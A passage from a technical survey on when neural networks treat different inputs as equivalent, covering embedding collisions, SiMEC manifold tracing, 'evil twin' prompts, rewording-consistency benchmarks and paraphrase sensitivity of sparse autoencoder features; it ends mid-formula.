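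Each altered photograph produces two errors. The altered cat has nearly the same embedding as the dog, although the two are visibly different, which is a false merge. There is also a false split, because the altered cat looks identical to the original cat but has a very different embedding. As with the paracetamol questions in an answer cache, no cosine threshold can correct both errors. Any system that receives only the embedding will also treat the altered cat as a dog.

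Salman and colleagues show that images with obviously different content can have nearly identical embeddings. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem does not establish whether images with identical embeddings look different to people.

The encoder's Jacobian J, a table of how fast each output value changes with each input value, helps to explain why this is possible. ImageBind turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,024 numbers, so J has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which builds metamers for networks that process graphs, gives a formula for the number of independent directions in which an input can change without affecting the output, at least for very small changes. The formula is the number of input values minus the rank of J. The rank is the number of independent directions that do affect the output, and it can't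 exceed the number of rows, so at every image ImageBind has at least 149,504 independent directions that don't affect its output.

The remaining directions affect the embedding by very different amounts, and a tiny change along some of them can move it a long way. Salman and colleagues estimate that the embedding changed about 100 times faster along the directions their search chose than along random ones, and about 10,000 times faster than along free ones.

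The comparison with random directions also suggests that ordinary camera noise is unlikely to make a cat's embedding match a dog's. These constructed pairs show that inputs with matching embeddings can mean different things to people, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. To estimate that, we need naturally occurring pairs, such as the CLIP-blind pairs that Tong and colleagues found in existing collections.

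### Tracing a class with SiMEC

The searches above find one equivalent input at a time. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2025) instead presents SiMEC (Singular Metric Equivalence Class), an algorithm that starts from an input and moves through nearby inputs that give the same output.

SiMEC measures the distance between two inputs by how much their outputs differ. If the input changes by a small step v, the output changes by about Jv, and the squared length of that change is vᵀJᵀJv. Mathematicians call this pulling the output's metric back to the input. The matrix JᵀJ contains everything needed to calculate these distances. Its eigenvectors are the directions that it stretches without turning, and each eigenvalue gives the amount of stretching. A step along an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero leaves the output unchanged, as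 long as the step is small enough. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute J and JᵀJ at the current point.
2. Find the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero.
3. Choose one of them at random.
4. Take a small step along it.

For f(x, y) = x + y, J is the single row (1, 1), and every entry of the two-by-two matrix JᵀJ is 1. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (2, 2), so that direction has eigenvalue 2. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so that direction has eigenvalue 0, and moving along it doesn't change f. Starting from (3, 1), SiMEC might move to (3.5, 0.5) and then to (4, 0), keeping the sum at 4. The metamer (6, −2) from the earlier example lies further along the same line.

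The steps have to be small because most classes are curved. For example, the inputs for which x² + y² = 1 form a circle. At (1, 0) the free direction points straight up, so a step in that direction leaves the circle. Each step of length δ along the free direction raises x² + y² by δ². Travelling a distance of 1 in ten steps raises it from 1 to 1.10, while taking a hundred steps raises it only to 1.01. SiMEC sets its step size from the eigenvalues at each point.

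Taking small steps is slow, because each step requires finding the eigenvectors of an n-by-n matrix, and the time this takes grows as n³. Going from 768 to 4,096 numbers per token multiplies the work by about 150. Benfenati and colleagues tested small models: two vision transformers, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR10), and two versions of the language model BERT, one that fills in missing words and one that detects hate speech. On a fast graphics processor, each step took 0.05 to 0.13 seconds per image patch and about 0.3 seconds per token.

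The comparison algorithm, SiMExp, steps along the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues and so leaves the class. The table shows how many times per 1,000 steps two of the model's possible answers swapped places in its ranking, using the larger of two step sizes.

| Model's task | SiMEC (stays in the class) | SiMExp (leaves the class) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.07 | 11.91 |
| Small photographs | 0.12 | 18.70 |
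| Missing words | 0 | 3.25 |
| Hate speech | 0 | 3.64 |

SiMEC never changed the model's top answer, as intended, but it can only reach inputs connected to the starting point by a path along which the output stays the same. For example, the function f(x) = x² gives 1 for both 1 and −1, but every path between them passes through 0, where the output is 0, so SiMEC could not get from one to the other. If a model gives the same output for two very different groups of inputs, SiMEC may explore one group and miss the other.

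Text is harder. SiMEC moves through embeddings, and BERT has only about 30,000 tokens, each with a fixed embedding before the model adds position information. Nearly all the points between those embeddings correspond to no text, as in the regions that Casadio and colleagues verified. To get readable sentences, Benfenati and colleagues use BERT's own word-prediction layers to convert each point into a token. In a 2024 version of the paper, they warn that the steps and the decoded sentences don't correspond one to one.

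Benfenati and colleagues checked whether the model gives the same answer after decoding. The median difference between its predictions for SiMEC's points and for the decoded inputs was 0.0. But the decoded inputs changed very little from one step to the next, by 0.002 on average compared with 0.083 for SiMExp. If the decoder often returns the original words, the predictions will agree simply because the input is the same. To test whether meaning is preserved, we would need decoded inputs that differ from the original, and people to compare them with it.

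With images, more of the points are usable, but a simple random search finds few of them. In the 2024 version, 1,000 SiMEC steps on a digit took about 339 seconds. A random search produced up to 36,000 images in the same time, and on average all but 19 of them were almost a single shade.

### Prompts with similar outputs

Since SiMEC's points in embedding space mostly match no text, a search for equivalent prompts can work with tokens directly. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, look for a second prompt that leads a language model to produce similar outputs. They measure the difference between an original prompt p* and a candidate p by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

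KL = average of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)]

P(d | p) is the probability that the model writes the text d after the prompt p, and the average is over texts the model writes after p*. The divergence is zero only if each text has the same probability after both prompts.

"Prompts have evil twins" describes a method that generates 100 texts from an original prompt, then searches for a new prompt that makes those texts most probable, replacing a few tokens at a time. The result is often gibberish, which the paper calls an evil twin. For example, the twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". For comparison, the researchers also gave GPT-4 the texts and asked it to guess a prompt that could have produced them.

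| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | Divergence of the guess | Divergence of the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI. | What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI? | 14.0 | 4.3 |

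A divergence of 4.4 means that a typical text is e^4.4, or about 80, times more probable after the original prompt than after the twin. For a divergence of 16.3, the factor is about 12 million. These factors accumulate over the whole text, so in a text of 100 tokens they average about 4.5% and 18% per token. The twins' output distributions are therefore close to the originals' but not identical.

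The best version of the search starts from GPT-4's guess, and its result was closer to the original prompt than the guess was in 92 of 100 cases. But GPT-4 never saw the original prompt, and its guesses often change the meaning, so the 92 cases don't show that gibberish works better than a good paraphrase. The guess for the soil prompt, for example, leaves out the number of ways and adds a garden. A fairer comparison would use paraphrases that people had judged equivalent to the original.

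Melamed and colleagues also gave 100 twins built for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 13 other models. GPT-4 rated how well each response answered the original prompt on a scale from 1 to 3. Vicuna-7B got the top rating for 71 twins, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. This test is less strict than the divergence, because two quite different responses can both answer a prompt.

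Evil twins transfer between models much better than the late-layer metamers of standard image models do, probably in part because they aren't complete gibberish. The example above keeps the words "aerate", "soil" and "ways", and a person or another model could guess the request from those. A later study, *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec et al., 2024), supports this explanation. It examined machine-generated prompts from several language models and found that the last token is often intelligible and strongly affects the output. Some of the other tokens could be removed, some could be replaced with unrelated ones, and some were keywords loosely related to the output. Experts could reliably pick out the most influential tokens.

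Evil twins are evidence only of equivalent output. Few people would say that a string of fragments means the same as a well-formed question, even if they could guess the question from it. The model's internal states almost certainly differ too. A researcher who grouped prompts by how close their outputs were would put the twin with the original prompt and might leave out a good paraphrase.

### Small changes that people notice and models ignore

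An ordinary adversarial example is an input with a small change that people consider irrelevant but that changes the model's answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues study the reverse in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). In what they call an invariance-based adversarial example, a small change to an image changes its correct label but not the model's answer. Unlike a metamer built from noise, such an image is close to a natural image and still shows something recognisable.

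Some of the models that Tramèr and colleagues tested came with a certificate, a proof that the model's answer stays the same for every image within a certain distance of a given one. The researchers altered images of handwritten digits within that distance until human labellers read a different digit. Because the certificate still applied, the model still gave its original answer, which was now wrong.

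For example, suppose pixel values run from 0 for blank paper to 1 for full ink, and a certificate covers all changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. We can fade a handwritten 1 to a strength of 0.6 and add a horizontal bar of strength 0.4 at the top. Many people would now read a 7, but the certificate guarantees that the model will still label it a 1. At a limit of 0.5, every image can be turned into the same uniform grey, so a model with valid certificates for a 1 and an 8 would have to give both digits the same label as the grey image.

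More generally, if a model labels two images differently and has a certificate of radius ε for each, the images must be more than 2ε apart in this measure. Otherwise, an image halfway between them would need both labels. Test images with different labels may all be that far apart, so the test shows no problem, even though people could easily draw different digits that lie closer together. Tramèr and colleagues trace excessive invariance to this kind of gap in standard datasets, which lets a model predict the labels from overly robust features.

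Tramèr and colleagues also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models less accurate on invariance-based ones. This seems to conflict with the benefit of adversarial training for metamers, but the two tests use different inputs. Feather and colleagues started from noise and mostly reached images far from the original, while Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes to the original that altered its meaning. Training a model to ignore small changes can improve its results on metamers and worsen them on invariance-based examples.

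The same trade-off can affect models that judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. In *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022), Chen, Ji and Evans found that standard adversarial training could make models for paraphrase detection and entailment more likely to miss small edits that change the correct answer. Replacing "in a day" with "at once" in a question about paracetamol is one such edit. Chen and colleagues propose training on edits that preserve the meaning together with edits that change it, so that the model learns which edits should change its answer.

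## Comparing a model's answers to reworded inputs

In the most common test of invariance, a researcher rewords a prompt, runs the model on both versions and compares the answers. If the answers differ, the researcher concludes that the model doesn't treat equivalent inputs alike. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals.

But the rewording may have changed the question. For example, asking how much paracetamol someone can take "at once" is different from asking how much they can take "in a day". A model that correctly gives two different answers will then look inconsistent.

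Suppose a model's answers differ on 8% of pairs, and 5% of the pairs aren't equivalent. If the answers differ on every non-equivalent pair, the model is inconsistent on 3 of every 95 equivalent pairs, or 3.2%. If they differ on none of them, it is inconsistent on 8 of every 95, or 8.4%. The true rate of inconsistency could be anywhere between these two figures. When non-equivalent pairs are as common as changed answers, the lower figure is zero.

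### What remains after stricter filtering

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question several times, and GPT-4.1-mini and an entailment model then filtered out rewordings that seemed to change the meaning. The researchers graded every answer and calculated the mismatch rate, which is the share of questions for which the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across all wordings.

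As with altered images, average accuracy can hide these changes, because gains and losses can cancel out. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wordings and by majority vote, but the two grades differed on 23.1% of the questions.

Five annotators checked whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the filter on 92.4% of pairs for GSM8K, 94.6% for MATH-500, 96.9% for SimpleQA and 98.0% for TruthfulQA. If all these pairs had passed the filter, 7.6% of the GSM8K rewordings changed the question's meaning, more than the best models' mismatch rate of about 3%. The majority vote gives some protection, since one bad rewording can't outvote seven good ones. It helps less if an unclear question leads to several bad rewordings.

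For GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues also tried requiring a second judge to accept each rewording, which raised agreement with the annotators to about 97.7%. The table shows some of the mismatch rates.

| Model | GPT-4.1-mini as only judge | GPT-5.4-mini added | GPT-5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 2.18% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 2.67% | 1.98% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 4.78% | 4.12% | 4.17% |
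| LLaMA-3 8B | 13.68% | 12.62% | 13.10% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.34% | 23.14% | 22.53% |

Adding GPT-5 as a second judge halved the mismatch rate of GPT-4.1-mini but hardly changed that of Mistral 7B. We would expect this if the second judge removes bad pairs, in which the rewording changed the question's meaning. A strong model will often answer the altered question correctly, but its answer looks wrong because it doesn't match the answer to the original. A weak model gets many answers wrong anyway, so bad pairs add little to its total. The drop for GPT-4.1-mini is only about 13 questions out of 989, but the rates for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o fell too.

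As the second judge, GPT-5.4-mini rejected far more rewordings than GPT-5 did. It left an average of 4.4 per question, compared with 7.3 for GPT-5 and 8.4 without a second judge. But the GPT-4 models' mismatch rates fell less with GPT-5.4-mini than with GPT-5, so a judge that rejects more rewordings isn't necessarily better at finding the bad ones.

The stricter filter shows that most of the weak models' inconsistency doesn't come from bad pairs that a second judge can catch. But it can't remove pairs that both judges wrongly accept. People still disagreed with the filter on about 2.3% of pairs, which is more than GPT-4.1-mini's remaining mismatch rate. The stricter test also covered only GSM8K.

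### How many wordings of a question a model can handle

In October 2026, the same group published *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues), which measures the share of a question's wordings that a model answers correctly. They call this share the question's accessibility for that model. If a model answers six of eight wordings correctly, the accessibility is 0.75. The study covers six benchmarks, with 18 to 21 models on each and typically 7 to 10 wordings per question. The table gives medians across models, so its last three columns may not add up to 100%.

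| Benchmark | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Right in some wordings | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94% | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| MATH-500 | 84% | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 74% | 58% | 24% | 16% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71% | 46% | 37% | 13% |
| TruthfulQA | 49% | 19% | 55% | 23% |
| SimpleQA | 3% | 0.5% | 6% | 94% |

As with altered images, the number of versions tried affects the result. A question with a true accessibility of 0.9 has a 48% chance of getting seven correct answers out of seven and a 35% chance of getting ten out of ten.

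Bad rewordings also matter more here than in a majority vote, because a single one can move a question from "every" to "some". If a share b of rewordings is bad and they are spread at random, the chance that a set of k rewordings contains at least one is

1 − (1 − b)^k

For GSM8K, with b = 2.3% and k = 7, this is 15%. Bad rewordings could therefore account for up to 15 of the 20 points in the "some wordings" column. For TruthfulQA, with b = 2% and k = 9, it is 17%, so most of the 55% must have another cause. The estimates of b come from human checks of 1,072 pairs from three of the benchmarks, not including MMLU or BFCL. The number of pairs from each benchmark and the agreement rates for SimpleQA and TruthfulQA are the same as in the July study, so these checks are probably not independent of that study.

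Two models with the same average can also handle rewording very differently. Suppose one model answers half of the questions correctly in every wording and the other half incorrectly in every wording, while a second has an accessibility of 0.5 on every question. Both average 0.5. If we try five wordings of each question, the first model gets all five right on 50% of questions and the second on 3%. The first gets at least one right on 50% of questions and the second on 97%.

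Real models show a milder version of this. LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B have almost the same average accessibility on MMLU, but LLaMA-3 8B is 10.0 points better at answering all five wordings correctly and 9.3 points worse at answering at least one correctly. A researcher who needs a model to respond the same way to every wording in a class would prefer LLaMA-3 8B.

### Separating rewording from chance

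A model's answers can also differ by chance. Matta and colleagues attributed the gap in confidence between two wordings to separate sampling. Faghih and colleagues tested for this by giving four models seven wordings of each question and sampling five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the disagreement rate was 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% within one wording.

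This rules out chance as the full explanation, but bad pairs could also make answers to different wordings disagree. If 2% of rewordings are bad, about 4% of pairs of rewordings would include a bad one. That could explain at most 4 of the 10.6 points between the two rates, so Qwen-3 8B does seem to be sensitive to wording.

Most of the group's other results use greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token. This should give the same answer every time, but small differences in the computation can change the text. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on GSM8K with the same settings, its answer to the original wording switched between right and wrong on 1.0% of the questions. Its mismatch rate under the strictest filter was 1.35%, so for this model and benchmark, rewording adds little inconsistency beyond the variation between identical runs.

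*FormInv* (2026) reports almost no variation when nine models repeatedly judged the same statement of a theorem, and attributes all the variation between wordings to the wording itself. But the study cached responses. If the repeated prompts received cached responses, they would have shown no variation however random the models were. Measuring that randomness requires running the model again for each repeat.

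### Effects of the scoring method

Even if a model gives equivalent answers to two wordings of a prompt, a scoring program may count only one as correct. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format.

A common way to score multiple-choice questions ignores what the model writes. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers and takes the most probable one. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When Gemini 2.0 Flash read the written answers and compared them with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17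 for these scores, but twelve scores that far apart can't have such a small standard deviation. A range of 0.017 would fit.)

The ranking of models also became more stable. Among four open models, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. For maths problems, the correlation was already 0.96 with the usual scoring program, which treats 1/4 and 0.25 as equal.

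This is good evidence that rigid scoring can make consistent answers look inconsistent. It doesn't show that models are invariant to rewording, because Hua and colleagues changed only the template around each question, and because a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. When they had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, only 73% of the questions got the same grade under all 12 templates. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 52%.

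Rigid scoring is also unlikely to explain the results of Faghih and colleagues, who used several language models to grade factual answers and counted equal numbers as the same answer. Their grades can hide inconsistency, though. A model that answers 3 g to one wording of the question about a day's paracetamol and 5 g to another is graded incorrect both times, so it looks consistent. Researchers have to compare the answers themselves to catch this.

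### Other ways of establishing equivalence

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested seven models on 19 science and maths problems. Although the paper is about AI agents, the models only had to solve written problems. Each problem appeared in eight versions: unchanged, paraphrased, with its facts reordered, expanded, shortened, in an academic setting, in a business setting, and with a contrasting scenario added. Fixed rules or a language model produced the changes, and people checked the results, but the paper doesn't report how often the checkers agreed. It acknowledges that the contrasting scenario doesn't strictly preserve meaning.

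The researchers scored each solution by its cosine similarity to a reference solution and called a response stable if this score changed by less than 0.05. The share of stable responses ranged from 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. All the rates match whole numbers out of 152 (19 problems times eight versions), so they seem to include the unchanged problems. With one run per version, each unchanged problem would be compared with itself and automatically count as stable. Without those 19 comparisons, the two rates would be 16.5% and 76.7%.

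Neither figure measures how often the models gave the same answer, because cosine similarity can stay high when a number in the answer changes and fall when only the wording does. The models also sampled their answers at random, so some answers would have changed without any rewording of the inputs.

de Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models within a family are less robust. By their own stability rate, this holds only for Qwen3. The larger Hermes model was stable in 67.1% of cases and the smaller one in 50.7%, and for gpt-oss the rates were 64.5% and 27.0%.

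People's answers can be a better check of equivalence. In *InvariantBench*, Wasi, Khan and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,200 problems, each in four forms meant to satisfy a "strict invariance contract". Changing the form lowered accuracy by 1–5% for strong models and by more than 10 percentage points for smaller ones. People were fully consistent on more than 98% of problems, the best models on more than 48%, and most models on fewer than 5%. People would probably have answered differently if a new form had changed the right answer, so their consistency suggests that few forms did.

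The models' low rates are harder to interpret. If a model must answer every form of a problem correctly to count as fully consistent, a model that can't solve the problems will also score badly. A model that answers each of the four forms correctly half the time, independently of the others, would be fully consistent on only about 6% of problems.

Researchers can also construct equivalent problems with formal rules. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) replaces steps in a formal argument with logically equivalent ones, then converts the result into ordinary language. Even advanced models were much less accurate on the new versions. *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* uses the fact that one geometry problem can have Euclidean, coordinate and vector forms. In such cases the answer provably stays the same, though one form may be harder to solve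 than another.

Even when two formulas are logically equivalent, the sentences that express them may mean different things to a reader. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 350 families of questions and finds that changes involving negation cause more inconsistency than ordinary rewording. One example is "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" The two negations are supposed to cancel, so the correct answer is "Yes". But in ordinary English, "Is it not the case that taxes have risen?" asks whether taxes have risen. Read the same way, the question about cats asks whether it is untrue that they are mammals, and the correct answer is "No". Some of the inconsistency the study attributes to models may therefore come from ambiguous questions.

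### Invariances that models share

A researcher can also compare two models without first deciding which changes preserve meaning. *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (2023) changes inputs in ways that target one linguistic ability at a time, and measures how far two models are invariant to the same changes. Large models shared many of the invariances of models of various sizes, but only other large models shared the invariances of large models.

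The result therefore depends on which model's invariances are checked against the other's. Suppose a small model's output stays the same after 10 of 100 changes to the input, and a large model's output stays the same after those 10 and 20 others. The large model shares all 10 of the small model's invariances, but the small model shares only 10 of the large model's 30.

This method compares models with each other, so it can't show whether they are right to treat two inputs as equivalent. If both models wrongly treat "in a day" and "at once" as the same, the comparison won't reveal the error. The study also used old models, including GPT-2 and the InstructGPT family, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

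### Using rewordings to estimate uncertainty

Some researchers assume that their rewordings are equivalent and use the differences between a model's answers to estimate how far it can be trusted. Song, Ji and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason for this in *Inv-Entropy*. Let f\* be the function that gives the right answer and f the model's approximation to it. By definition, f\* is constant across equivalent inputs, so any variation in f across them is an error, even if we don't know the right answer.

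For example, let f\*(x, y) = x + y and f(x, y) = x + 2y. The inputs equivalent to (3, 1) lie on the line x + y = 4. If we move along this line by a small random distance with variance σ², the model's output varies with variance σ²/2. Song and colleagues prove that for small changes this variance is approximately

σ² ‖∇f‖² sin² θ

where the gradient ∇f is the direction in which f rises fastest, its length ‖∇f‖ measures how fast, and θ is the angle between the gradients of f and f\*. Here ‖∇f‖² is 5 and sin² θ is 0.1, which again gives σ²/2. The variance is zero when the two gradients are parallel, so it detects only errors that make the model vary within a class. A model that is always wrong by the same amount would pass.

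The proof requires inputs that really are equivalent, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that these are difficult to sample and that their rewordings may change the meaning. To allow for this, they take the similarity of the inputs into account. They start with the original question and nine rewordings, and build a table Pₓ, in which the entry for wordings i and j is their similarity divided by the sum of wording i's similarities to all ten. A second table, P_y, does the same for the answers. If pᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the product P_y Pₓ, the measure is

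H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

averaged over repeated samples of the answers.

The more similar the embedding model rates the rewordings, the less this measure can distinguish a consistent model from an inconsistent one. Suppose each of ten wordings has a similarity of 1 to itself and s to each of the others. If all ten answers are the same, H is 2.30 for any value of s. If the answers have no similarity to one another, H is 3.10 for s = 0.5, 2.43 for s = 0.9, and 2.30 for s = 1.

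In tests with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the measure was better than semantic entropy at identifying wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.788 on a set of trivia questions and 0.780 on MMLU, compared with 0.579 and 0.518 for semantic entropy. Results improved when Song and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's paraphrases with more varied rewordings from their algorithm, GAAP. GAAP deletes key words or replaces them with synonyms, broader terms or narrower terms, then splices parts of the resulting sentences together.

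Many of these edits change the question. For example, if "drug" replaces "paracetamol", a question about the daily dose no longer has a definite answer. The method may still help detect wrong answers, because a model that doesn't know an answer may react more erratically to any change in the prompt. But its success at spotting errors isn't evidence that the rewordings kept the question's meaning.

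## Tests on internal features and activations

A model can give the same answer to two wordings but process them differently, so researchers also compare its activations. Because of the injectivity theorem, they can't expect the complete states to match exactly, and they need to test whether some part of the state stays the same. That part can be a single feature, a subspace (a set of directions) or a component such as an attention head.

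### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in a model's activations often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite the activations in a more readable form. It turns the list of activations z into a much longer list of feature values f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds z as

z ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction and b is a fixed offset. A feature is active when its value is above zero. To learn what a feature stands for, researchers read the texts on which it is most active. If those texts all mention watermelons, the researchers label the feature "watermelon".

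A feature that activates on some texts about watermelons may be inactive on many others. Someone who reads only the texts that activate it can be misled, because they will never notice these false splits.

### The sensitivity test

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, count such failures. For each feature, they take three steps:

1. They run the model on two million tokens of ordinary text and collect 15 short passages that activate the feature.
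2. They show these passages to GPT-4.1-mini and ask it for new ones that share the same traits.
3. They run the model on ten new passages. The share that activates the feature is its sensitivity.

GPT-4.1-mini gets no description of the feature. In early experiments, adding an automated description made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

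The most detailed results come from an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of the small language model Gemma 2 2B. An automated test rated 1,347 of the studied features as highly interpretable. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (2%) with 0.2 or less. Chance explains few of these low scores. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.9, only about two of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or less on ten passages.

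The 6% applies only to the 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features that Tian and colleagues kept. They excluded rare features and those that stayed inactive on more than a tenth of their own passages after the passages were shortened. The share among all features could be quite different.

The new passages may also cause some of the failures. About 30% of the passages had five or fewer tokens before the word that was supposed to activate the feature, and failures were more common in these passages. Eight interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and the lack of context may explain three of them.

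To check that the new passages resembled the old ones, annotators compared 102 texts with examples that activated a feature, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, and only one as "unrelated". They rated 83% of the 24 texts that did activate it as indistinguishable. With so few texts, the true difference between these rates could be much larger. One of the annotators was also an author of the paper. Still, the check makes it unlikely that most of the failures to activate the feature came from passages that didn't resemble the examples.

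Even a perfect score would not show that a feature tracks the meaning of whole sentences, because the texts it is active on may share only a topic. In the paper's watermelon example, one passage lists the ingredients of a sorbet and another names Oklahoma's state vegetable. Similarly, a feature for paracetamol should be active on both the question about a daily dose and the one about a single dose. The test also measures only false splits, so a feature that is active on every text would score 1.

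### Wider autoencoders

Researchers often build wider SAEs, with more features, to capture finer distinctions. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as width grows. It was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained after they adjusted for how often features are active. They also report a decline for smaller SAEs of seven types, but it seems to be tiny. An appendix gives averages for Gemma 2 2B of 0.984 with 4,000 features and between 0.978 and 0.986 with 65,000.

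One possible cause is feature absorption, which earlier researchers had described. Suppose an SAE has a feature for mathematics and a narrower one for algebra. The SAE is trained to use few features at a time, so on a text about algebra it may use only the narrower one. The mathematics feature then doesn't activate on that text, and its other examples give no sign of this exception. A wider SAE has more narrow features, so this can happen more often.

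A researcher who compares two wordings by a single SAE feature could therefore find a difference that comes from the SAE. The model's activations might represent the shared meaning in both cases, but the SAE might assign it to different features.

### Why features drop out under paraphrase

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases of whole texts, which brings the test closer to sameness of meaning. It defines sensitivity as the chance that a feature active on the original text stays active on the paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote two paraphrases of each of 150 texts, and 295 of the 300 pairs remained after manual review. The paper doesn't report how many people reviewed the pairs or how often they agreed.

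They studied TopK SAEs, which score every feature, keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero. Any negative scores among the top k also become zero. Suppose k is 2 and features A, B and C score 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0 on the original text, so A and B are active. If they score 5.0, 3.0 and 3.1 on the paraphrase, C replaces B, although B's score has hardly changed.

The number of features kept, k, mattered much more than the width. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of k. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of the activations in a separate sample.

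| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features kept: 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width: 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

The SAEs reconstructed the activations better as k grew, so choosing among them by reconstruction alone would select those with the least reliable rare features.

Scores near the cut-off are closer together when k is large. The gap between the last feature kept and the first one dropped was below 0.01 for 10% of examples at k = 32 and for 54% at k = 128. Active features near the cut-off are also more likely to become inactive on the paraphrase. This happened to 94% of the eighth closest to the cut-off and 0.6% of the eighth farthest from it.

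Part of the decline may come from including weaker features in the average. If the scores stay the same, raising k from 32 to 128 keeps every feature that was active on both texts and adds features with lower scores, which are more likely to be active on only one text and so lower the average. Huang and colleagues trained a new SAE for each setting, so this may not be the whole explanation. Still, a low average doesn't show that the strongest features are unstable.

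Tian and colleagues found the opposite relation, in which SAEs with more active features had higher average sensitivity. Their test checks whether a feature becomes active anywhere in a new passage, whereas Huang and colleagues first average the activations over all the tokens in a text, even though the SAE was trained on single tokens. Tian and colleagues' selection of features also probably removed many weak ones of the kind that drop out in the other test. Running both tests on the same SAEs would help show which difference matters.

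### A repair and its side effect

Huang and colleagues also changed the training to make features more stable. Their method takes each feature that is active on the original text and compares its score on the paraphrase with the scores just below the cut-off. If the feature doesn't beat these competitors by a small margin, the SAE receives a penalty. The sensitivity of rare features changed as follows:

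| Model and texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, texts used to choose the settings | 0.585 | 0.707 |
| GPT-2, new texts | 0.467 | 0.555 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.929 | 0.946 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.647 | 0.639 |

The second row gives the fairest estimate for GPT-2, a gain of 8.8 percentage points. The SAE's error in reconstructing activations rose slightly, from 0.880 to 0.888. The method did little for Qwen, whose features were already stable, and nothing for Gemma.

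The repair may also make features less selective. In one comparison, the share of features that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755. The share that stayed active on a paraphrase of a different text rose almost as much, from about 0.45 to 0.51, so the gap between the two shares grew only from 0.238 to 0.248. Most of the improvement therefore came from features that stay active whatever the text means. Someone using these features to group texts by meaning would separate fewer texts that mean the same thing, but would group together more texts that mean different things.

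### Subspaces that stay fixed under rewording

Meaning may not correspond to any single feature, so Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, look for a set of directions. They compare edits that preserve a sentence's meaning with edits that change it, whereas SiMEC uses a model's derivatives to find directions that leave its output unchanged.

They start from an anchor such as "What is the official language of France?" A meaning-preserving edit is "Which language holds official status in France?" A small meaning-changing edit asks about the national currency of France, and a large one about the longest river in South America. For each edit, they record how far the model's state at the last token moves from the anchor's state. They then look for directions v with a high ratio

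λ(v) = vᵀS_changed v / vᵀS_preserved v

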